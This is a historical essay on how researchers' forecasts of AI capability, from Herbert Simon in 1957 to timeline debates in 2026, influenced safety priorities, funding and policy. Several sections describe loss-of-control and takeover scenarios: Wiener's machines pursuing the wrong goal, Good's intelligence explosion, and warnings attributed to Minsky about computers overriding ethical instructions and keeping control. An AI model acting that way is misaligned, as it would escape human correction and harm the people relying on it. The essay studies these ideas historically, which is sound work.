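# How leading researchers' confident predictions about AI shaped safety priorities, from the 1960s to 2026

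## How a forecast about AI can change what safety work gets done

Since the late 1950s, prominent researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly predicted when machines would match or surpass humans, with dates ranging from a few years to centuries away. These predictions matter to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, because people must commit time and money to safety work before they know what future machines will do. A funder who expects human-level machines in five years has reason to prepare differently from one who expects them in fifty.

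A capability forecast is a public statement of what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Safety priorities are the dangers that get attention, researchers, money and rules, and the order in which they get them. How far the forecasts set the priorities is a difficult historical question.

### What the forecasters are predicting

Most modern forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Definitions vary, and the choice of definition can move a forecast date by decades. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, refers to "most economically valuable work", while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research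 organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the term in 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He meant it to be looser than AGI, so a system that greatly accelerated science could qualify even if it lacked many human abilities. Superintelligence, a much higher standard, means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

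Some forecasters expect little time to pass between one level and the next. An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that would follow once AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats this feedback loop as plausible and says it could produce new capabilities before researchers had time to work out how to contain them.

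The danger raised most often alongside these forecasts is loss of control, in which advanced AI acts against human wishes and nobody can correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both AI systems actively undermining control and people passively giving it up. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. But preparation might have to start long before the danger appears, so dates matter a lot to people who take it seriously.

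A timeline is one person's estimate of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Ideally it is a probability distribution across years, but people usually quote a single year from it, such as the median or the mode. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level, and the mode is the most likely year. When a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities, the mode can be years earlier than the median.

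In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early dates. Kokotajlo had published a probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but he put only a 27% chance on arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance for some time after 2050. A newspaper could report either "2028" or "2030" as his forecast, and both would mislead readers. Academics may hope that people will read a named year as a median, but Ord thinks most people take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened.

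### What a forecast can change

A forecast can determine whether people discuss a danger at all. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once argued against working to prevent evil AI, comparing it to working on overpopulation on Mars, because such machines might be hundreds or thousands of years away. According to the policy researcher Helen Toner, whom Ord cites, "long timelines" once usually meant that AGI was at least 30 years away, so any work on controlling it was premature.

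A forecast can change which of the dangers people discuss comes first. In a scheme by Sarma and colleagues, people who think present methods will reach AGI by the early 2030s have reason to want urgent investment in safety, while those who expect it in the 2050s or later have reason to concentrate on governing today's narrower systems and avoid preparing too much. The scheme describes what would be reasonable, not what anyone did. A set of wargames that RAND researchers ran in 2024 comes somewhat closer to evidence. Participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had, though they were advising in an exercise with no budget at stake.

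Third, a forecast can affect how highly funders prioritize AI safety and how fast they spend. In May 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He added that without this view, risks from advanced AI would probably still have been a focus area for the funder Open Philanthropy, but that the view was important to ranking them as highly as he planned to. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a simple mathematical model in which, under assumptions its author finds plausible, the expected arrival date directly affects how fast safety funders should spend their capital.

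A forecast can also change the kind of work people choose. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that safety research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to be relevant if transformative AI comes soon, because the dangerous systems will then probably resemble current ones. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, applies this reasoning to whole strategies. In its view, detailed plans that rely on existing techniques are most valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, while outreach to school and university students, or support for early-career politicians, is more valuable if that happens in 2035 or 2045.

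### A fifteen-year research programme

The size of this last effect can be estimated with simple arithmetic. Suppose a group proposes basic research that will take 15 years and will help only if it finishes before AGI arrives. Suppose also that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it has not arrived already. If the median arrival date is M years away, the chance that AGI has still not arrived halves every M years, so the research finishes in time with probability 2^(−15/M).

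With a median 30 years away, that is 2^(−0.5), or about 71%. With a median five years away it is 2^(−3), or 12.5%. A two-year project suffers much less from the same change of view:

| Median arrival of AGI | 15-year programme finishes first | 2-year project finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years away | 71% | 95% |
| 10 years away | 35% | 87% |
| 5 years away | 12.5% | 76% |

A funder choosing between the two can calculate how much more benefit the long programme must offer to be the better bet. At a median of 30 years, it must offer about 1.35 times the benefit of the short project. At a median of five years, it must offer about six times the benefit. A change in the forecast can therefore reverse the decision even if the funder learns nothing new about the research itself.

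The constant yearly rate is a simplification that understates the chance of a late arrival in forecasts like Kokotajlo's. His median was about four years away when Ord wrote, and he left a 24% chance of arrival after January 2037, while a constant rate with the same median would leave about 15%. Real forecasts often have fatter tails than the formula, so slow work does somewhat better under them than the table suggests. Shorter projects may also lose less than people suppose. Ord writes that he had given up on writing another book because AI seemed too close. But he estimated that a book needs about five years to have an impact and gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the project kept 80% of its expected value.

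There is also a dispute about how much unfinished research is worth if advanced AI arrives soon. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) argues that a half-developed line of theory can still direct the AI systems that will take over alignment research, the effort to make AI pursue what people intend. On this view, even work that humans could not finish for decades deserves priority now. A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short timelines probably make such work ten times less useful, and that the time would do more good if spent on existing systems or policy. The disagreement depends on how well future AI could use partial results, and nobody had much evidence on that in 2025.

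The same timeline can also support different plans. Forethought distinguishes how likely a scenario is from how much difference someone's effort would make in it. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, its note favours a focus on early scenarios for experienced researchers who can start at once, and on somewhat later ones for funders, who need time to spend large sums well. Google DeepMind's safety plan instead assumes that the timeline is uncertain and that AI developers will continue with present methods. It aims for an "anytime" approach, which the company could put into place at any point, and leaves risks specific to superintelligence for later research.

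### Capability claims and danger claims

People often combine a forecast of capability ("machines will do X by year Y") with a claim about danger ("if machines do X, Z may follow"). The claim about danger can be true even if the forecast is wrong.

The chance that an AI capability causes harm by a given year is roughly the chance that it exists by then, multiplied by the chance of harm if it does. Someone who gives the capability a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 10% chance of causing harm if it arrives, would estimate a 5% risk over the decade. If a better forecast would have given it only a 10% chance of arriving, the risk was really 1%. The forecaster overestimated the urgency, although the chance of harm if the capability arrives is still 10%.

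In a 2022 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examines the risk that AI systems will gain power in pursuit of aims their makers never intended. He notes that his main arguments do not depend on such systems arriving in any particular period. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise lists the arrival date as a separate premise from those about power-seeking and human disempowerment. In his remark about Mars, Ng disputes the date but largely leaves the claim of danger unchallenged.

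The two claims are not wholly independent, though. If the systems arrive later, people have more years to make them safe, which should lower the chance of harm. A forecaster who misjudged how machines would develop may also have misjudged what they would be like, including their dangers. A failed forecast can also reduce trust in a speaker's or group's other claims, whether or not the failure is a good reason to doubt them.

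### Why influence is hard to prove

Forecasts about AI, funding and technical progress tend to rise and fall together. A striking new system makes researchers more optimistic, attracts investors and alarms the public within a few months. In an AI winter, when funding and interest decline after AI has fallen short of expectations, bold forecasts become rarer and research budgets shrink. The dates alone therefore don't show which of these changes caused the others.

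Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues point to Moore's Law, the engineer Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of computer chips. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a baseline for its planning documents, and Moore himself came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Those documents are unusually good evidence of influence because they mention the forecast explicitly, and AI safety has few documents like them.

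The best-remembered forecasts may not show what most researchers expected. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old AI predictions to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, found that later writers commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the most famous ones. Of the 65 forecasts in the collection he examined, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews. Most early publications in the field gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down.

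Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* observes that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list old predictions that look prescient, while writers who doubt it list ones that failed badly. Vague wording makes this selection easier. The paper quotes a 1964 prediction that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and raises the question of what would count as one.

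A claim that a forecast changed safety priorities needs documented evidence, such as a funder, official or researcher citing the forecast as a reason for a decision. The forecast must also have come before the decision, because people can settle on a priority and then find a predicted date to suit it. Ord expects many government ministers to do much the same when experts tell them how uncertain the timing is. The claim must also hold up against other explanations, such as new technical results, commercial competition, war and changes of government. These tests apply as much to Herbert Simon's predictions of the 1950s as to the timetables of today's company heads.

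In 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had long worked on the technical side of alignment, announced that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. MIRI's newsletter explains that its leaders had become increasingly pessimistic that humanity would solve the alignment problem "in time". This is a documented link between a view about timing and a change in the kind of work, but the pessimism rested on how hard the problem looked as well as on how soon advanced AI might arrive. MIRI's strategy update (2024) also credits developments such as the release of ChatGPT with making many groups readier to discuss human extinction from AI, so a product launch explains part of a change that might otherwise be attributed to a forecast.

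## Herbert Simon's automation forecasts and the fear of mass unemployment, 1957 to 1966

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, made some of the best-known early forecasts about AI at a conference banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had prepared the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

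The audience worked in operations research, which used mathematics and computers to solve well-defined problems such as scheduling a factory's production. Simon told them that computers would soon take on the ill-defined problems that executives settled by judgement and intuition. He based this on a handful of programs that used heuristics, rules of thumb for trying the most likely paths first instead of checking every possibility. He had written one of them, the Logic Theorist, with Newell and J. C. Shaw, and it found proofs for theorems in logic. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes Simon at length, including his admission that successful examples were "still very few".

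He then made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Computers would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. Other pioneers, including I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, soon made equally bold forecasts.

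### The four predictions against their deadline

The chess prediction clearly failed. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a critique of the field that the RAND Corporation circulated. Dreyfus thought no program could play even amateur chess, but a machine beat him while his paper was in press, according to the MIT researcher Seymour Papert in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Simon told the interviewer Doug Stewart in *Herbert A. Simon* (1994) that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came, and that winning the world championship would take 40 years instead of 10. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, a little under 40 years after the talk.

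Simon's prediction about mathematics took almost as long to come true. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the 52 theorems its makers chose from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work of logic, but people had already proved all of them. In 1966 a person guiding an interactive program towards a known theorem noticed that one of the program's equations settled a related open question. Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, dates the fulfilment of Simon's prediction to 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve.

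Simon counted the music prediction as a success. He had played unidentified recordings of two computer compositions from the University of Illinois to several professional musicians, who found the music aesthetically interesting. But he had predicted music that critics would accept as having "considerable aesthetic value", which is a higher standard. He had mentioned in the 1957 talk that a competent judge found the Illinois computer's music aesthetically interesting, so by the lower standard he was predicting something that had already happened. The journalist Gilbert Burck reported in his Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) that one of the pieces, the *Illiac Suite*, was generally considered "no great shakes".

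Psychology moved in the direction Simon predicted, but later than he predicted. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter, had still run no simulations of thinking by 1969. Psychologists widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers began to reach their laboratories in the late 1970s.

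Read strictly, none of the four predictions had come true by November 1967, though the one about music is arguable. Simon never accepted this. He stood by the predictions in 1964, claimed three of the four as successes in 1994, and in a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" that he would repeat. The missed deadlines did his career no obvious harm. He and Newell shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. The field may have lost more trust than he did. Papert fiercely defended Simon's honesty against Dreyfus, but admitted that doubts about the reliability of AI researchers were in the background of many discussions.

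### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon made his most quoted forecast in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of the future. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be technologically capable of doing "any work that a man can do". People who quote this line often omit the next part of the passage, about the work people would actually be doing by then. Simon expected them to keep a comparative advantage in jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in services that depended on face-to-face contact. He also expected them to do some of the less routine problem solving.

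Under comparative advantage, each person or machine does the tasks at which it is relatively most productive, even if another could do them better. If a machine is a hundred times as fast as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as fast at digging, the two produce the most together when the machine keeps the books and the person digs.

Muehlhauser thinks the context makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. But people can have a comparative advantage even when machines are better at everything, so the missing sentences qualify the forecast about jobs much more than the one about machines. No machine in 1980 could do all the work a person could, so the technical prediction was wrong even when read in context. The economic prediction proved more accurate, and the economist Richard Langlois, in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*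 (2002), judged that the essay's predictions had held up remarkably well.

Simon was still making the economic argument in 1965. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* cites him for the view that people and machines can both be fully employed, regardless of which is more productive. He made very bold claims about machines but was reassuring about work, unlike the heads of AI companies who forecast heavy job losses in the 2020s. However, the principle doesn't establish what the remaining jobs would pay, and it is less reassuring if machines become so cheap that an employer can buy one for every task.

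### Unemployment gets the official attention

While Simon was offering this reassurance, politicians in Washington were worrying about automation. In May 1961, when about 7% of the American labour force was out of work, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for a programme to retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years. He wanted to replace "skills made obsolete by automation and industrial change" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2014), particularly in areas of chronic unemployment. Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in March 1962.

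Two years later a group of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a far more radical memorandum. They called themselves the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, after simultaneous upheavals in automation, weapons and human rights. They argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines would produce almost unlimited goods with fewer and fewer workers. Since most people got their income from a job, the committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income. Burck dismissed the committee as "offbeat" and expected computers to keep the economy growing.

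In July 1964, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on a proposed commission to study automation. The published record, *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), includes letters from the president of the machinists' union, the chairman of the manufacturer United Aircraft and academics who studied industrial relations. Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. A review in The New York Review of Books described the commission's task as "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Only two of its fourteen members, Howard Bowen and Robert Solow, were economists. The sociologist Daniel Bell was also a member.

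The commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966, when unemployment had fallen to 3.8%. The commission concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs but not the need for work, and that faster economic growth could keep unemployment down. It still recommended public jobs for people who could find no others, and a minimum income for families. It also recommended a continuous study of national goals and how well the country was meeting them.

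### Forecasts or factories?

The debate over mass unemployment was mostly about factories, and AI researchers' forecasts seem to have had little to do with it. Commentary's *Automation and the State* located the job losses in cars, steel, food processing and clothing, mature industries that seemed unlikely to grow fast enough to rehire the people they had shed. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, one writer cited a Labor Department study of technical changes likely to affect 36 industries over ten years. For 16 of them, the study mentioned no likely use for computers, and for six more it mentioned only office work.

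Burck's article is better evidence, because he knew and listed Simon's predictions. He divided the fears about computers into three and attributed the one about unemployment to "columnists and commentators". He discussed AI research to assess the other two: that computers would become intelligent enough to push people into a humiliating role, and that people would hand over moral and social decisions to them. If Simon's forecasts had been driving the alarm about jobs, Burck would probably have connected the two.

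Unemployment also explains only part of the fear. When Congress created the commission, the rate had already fallen to about 5%, though this was still above the 4% that the president's economic advisers considered normal. Computers probably made factory automation seem more threatening than earlier machinery had, and the Triple Revolution committee explicitly relied on them in its argument. But people were reacting to machines already in use, and their fear didn't depend on a forecast of when AI would match humans.

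The commission also reported 21 months before Simon's ten-year deadline, so his missed predictions can't explain why it played down the danger of mass unemployment. Low unemployment is a much more likely reason the fear faded.

### Norbert Wiener's warning and Arthur Samuel's reply

In these years people also discussed the danger that AI safety researchers would later care most about, but it led to no commission. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, described it in Science in May 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* starts with checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Their makers could not foresee the strategies they would adopt. Wiener argued that people might eventually understand such a machine,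 but a fast one could have finished its task by then. An off switch would therefore not be enough, he thought, if nobody knew in time that it was needed.

Norbert Wiener gave two examples of how a machine could pursue the wrong goal. A bottle factory programmed for maximum production might bankrupt its owner by making bottles that could not be sold. A military machine that learned from war games might win on points while destroying the country it was supposed to defend, if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. He wrote that people should therefore make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

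Wiener attached no date to the danger, so his warning could not be proved wrong by a missed deadline. Friends of his expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make any such prediction. His expectations of computers probably did affect how worried he was, though. In 1952 he had seen no great harm in them, partly because he believed they would always be severely limited, as the IBM researcher Arthur Samuel pointed out in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981). Dreyfus suspected that exaggerated claims for Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had also encouraged Wiener. Even if they had, the argument in *Science* depended much more on checkers, where a machine could beat its programmer.

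That person was Samuel, who replied in Science in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

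Samuel's argument is a good answer to the fear that computers will develop a will, but it doesn't address Wiener's concern well. The bottle factory in Wiener's example has no will and follows its instructions exactly, but those instructions differ from what its owner wanted. Such a difference could do harm through the intentions Samuel called "subsidiary".

Burck reports a stronger argument from Samuel. To build a more intelligent machine, Samuel argued, people would first have to understand intelligence better, so their ability to control machines would grow along with the machines' abilities. He allowed that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently, but he thought people were about as likely to build one as every American was to have a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion.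 Burck's own figures (10 billion cells at 5 cents each, with an average of 100 connections per cell at 1 cent each) give a total of about $10.5 billion.

Wiener publicized his concerns in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report. He said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand if people were not realistic about them, and he blamed intellectual laziness. Burck wrote that military and computer experts were already studying the problems caused by the speed of computers, but he named no project. There is no clear sign that anyone in the 1960s funded research on how to give machines the right purposes. Work on making computers more capable did receive funding. Dreyfus reported that five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years.

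Samuel did not change his mind. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in his 1981 comments he described Wiener's later concern as an almost paranoid obsession. Decades later, a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss the risks of advanced AI, came across the Science article and wrote a post, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, noting how strongly parts of the article overlap with the forum's own discussions.

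## I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and the funding cuts of the 1970s

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. He described a more drastic danger than Norbert Wiener had and put several dates on it, although Wiener would not date his. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, imagined a machine good enough to design a better machine. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand all scientific and technological problems over to machines. He thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

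In the same report he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5. The guess applied only if people managed to build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Muehlhauser followed Good's later dates through his publications:

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1979 (1972 to 1989) |
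| 1962 | An explosive development in science, led by machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | "More probable than not" by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus ten years |

Good's predictions were for different milestones, so their dates are not strictly comparable. But over eleven years his expected wait grew from about 20 years to about 24, and 2004, the latest year in his 1970 range, passed without the machine he had predicted.

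### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good supported his 1962 forecast with some reasoning about evolution. Life had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but had spent only the last million or so in human form. He concluded that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would cost many times more, but one equal to the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

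*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its best-known form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

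The first part of the argument follows from the definition. The explosion also depends on how hard each improvement is. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, the machines can complete any number of redesigns in under two years. If each takes twice as long, the tenth redesign alone takes 512 years.

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that later writers often leave out this condition. They also leave out the paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good therefore treated his forecast as a reason to hurry, even though he had recognised the danger of extermination six years earlier. His condition is also harder to meet than it sounds, because a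 machine that was not docile would have no obvious reason to explain how to control it. Its designers would have to solve at least part of the control problem before they switched it on.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took the opposite view on timing in 1963, which made him less worried. Asked what people would do if machines became smarter and started to take over, he said that, judging by the machines of the day, "this bridge is a long way in the future", if people ever had to cross it.

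### The robot in Life magazine

On 20 November 1970, Life magazine published a forecast with a much shorter timeline. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, the journalist Brad Darrach (1970) described a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute that could look at a room and plan how to move blocks around it. He quoted Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months it would educate itself to genius level. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and commonly replied, "give us 15 years".

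Darrach attributed most of the article's warnings to Minsky too. An autonomous computer might, without malice, write a program that overruled its ethical instructions. People could not simply unplug a system that ran a country's economy or defences, because that would be like cutting off the country's food supply. Once computers had control, "we might never get it back", and if people were lucky, the computers might keep them as pets. Minsky had supposedly warned the Pentagon, which paid for most of the research, "again and again".

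Minsky denied making the forecast and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach had described following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour, but Raphael said the team never demonstrated anything for him, because it was switching computer systems throughout his visit.

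Some of Darrach's errors can be identified without relying on anyone's memory. As Muehlhauser points out, Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that with the right equipment and some basic instructions, Shakey could explore the moon for months without direction from Earth, but according to the AI historian Daniel Crevier, the robot could barely negotiate straight corridors.

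The three-to-eight-year forecast therefore can't safely be attributed to Minsky, and neither can the warnings, since they depend on the same reporter. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had kept a copy of the rebuttal, so it is unclear which other quotations Minsky disputed.

In 1961 Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". They had not done so when he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that forecast failed in the 1990s. Minsky later recalled that he had really agreed with John McCarthy, the head of AI research at Stanford, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to 400 years. McCarthy gave a similar range, five to 500 years, in April 1972. But Muehlhauser found no record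 of Minsky endorsing this view before 1981, and it fits badly with what Minsky wrote in 1967.

### What 67 computer scientists thought about takeover

A poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field gives better evidence of what researchers believed. Donald Michie, who had worked with Good at Bletchley Park and now ran machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, published the results in *Nature* in "Machines and the Theory of Intelligence" (1973). About 27% of the scientists expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

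The poll also included a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie gave no exact figures and did not report how many people skipped the question. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that he explained little about the method. Still, at least a large minority of the field took the idea seriously in private.

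Many of the respondents who saw takeover as more than a negligible risk probably did not expect human-level machines soon. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample saw that risk but thought such machines were more than 20 years away. Most also expected intelligent machines to enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

The answers about timing were less wild than the field's reputation suggests. Grace (2015) observed in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of them had not yet turned out to be wrong. The middle group's predicted date passed in 2022, when AI still could not do everything an intelligent adult could.

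### Dreyfus, Pierce and the failure of machine translation

By 1972 critics had been attacking the field for years, mostly for failing to work. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate the AI research of Newell and Simon. Dreyfus argued that people, unlike digital programs, are dimly aware of things at the edge of their attention, can tell what is essential from what is accidental, and can cope with ambiguity without first removing it. He divided intelligent activity into four kinds and thought that two of them required these abilities and would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer.

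Muehlhauser found Dreyfus's critique largely correct and thought AI researchers had hardly answered it. No one seems to have lost a grant because of the critique. Dreyfus discussed what the programs could do and, apart from his remark about Wiener's fears, did not address whether they were dangerous.

The first large cut was to machine translation. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had sponsored, reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. According to a standard AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the American government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. The committee was judging whether machines could translate usefully, and the risk of AI takeover was not obviously relevant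 to that question.

The committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, had been skeptical for years. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told him that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false", and Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM computer could do with better programs. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" The optimists' forecasts had failed to persuade him long before their deadlines arrived, and his committee based its case on the poor translations.

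### Congress restricts military research

American AI research depended heavily on the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which had given the leading laboratories large sums without requiring them to compete formally or promise specific results. The Mansfield Amendment required the agency to fund research with a direct military purpose. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973.

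Congress imposed the restriction during the Vietnam War because members worried that the military was gaining too much power over university research. It applied to every field the Pentagon funded and had little to do with AI forecasts. AI laboratories had few other sources of money, partly because their work had not led to products that companies would pay for, so the restriction left them exposed.

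### The Lighthill report

Failed forecasts are much easier to find in Britain. In 1971 the head of the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it with several replies the next year as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

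James Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or assembling products in a factory. Category C used computers to study the brain and the mind. Category B, "building robots", was supposed to connect the other two. He saw respectable progress in A and C, and recommended that each move closer to its practical or scientific uses, but he thought B was failing.

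Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets larger. If a chess player has 30 legal moves at every turn, four moves by each side give about 656 billion sequences. He argued that programs succeeded only when people had given them a lot of knowledge about a particular subject. Michie's article describes one such program, a chemistry program called DENDRAL, which had to choose among 11,428,365 possible structures for one ether. Measurements from a mass spectrometer, combined with stored chemical theory, reduced these to 22,366, and one further kind of measurement left a single answer. Lighthill praised DENDRAL too, but as evidence that specialised knowledge worked and general methods did not.

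Lighthill also used the forecasts as evidence. Scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Because of these letters, he thought it wise to compare the field's past predictions with its performance. This is a documented link between forecasts and a funding decision, and it worked against the forecasters. He had consulted Good, Minsky, McCarthy and Michie, among others, but did not say who wrote the letters.

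It is less certain how much the forecasts mattered to the result. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council guided Lighthill before he began, and that he had long believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report in order to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The council was also receiving more applications for AI research, and researchers in Edinburgh were pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. The failed predictions gave Lighthill a good argument, but he and the council had other reasons to want the same outcome.

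Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected in his reply that Lighthill had defined the middle category, B, unfairly. Sutherland said that B should stand for basic research into how any mechanism could produce intelligent behaviour, and that the other two categories could hardly flourish without it. The council was not persuaded, and according to one history that Muehlhauser cites, the British government ended support for AI in all but two universities. Large-scale support returned only with the Alvey programme in the 1980s.

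Lighthill did not discuss machines taking over in his survey. He came closest when he admitted that it would always be hard to establish that a program for industrial and economic planning must produce acceptable plans and decisions. He mentioned this only in passing, but AI safety researchers later treated a similar problem as central. He also refused to base any decision on speculation about the years after 2000. Most of the scientists in Michie's poll expected human-level machines to arrive in those years, so his rule excluded any long-term danger from them.

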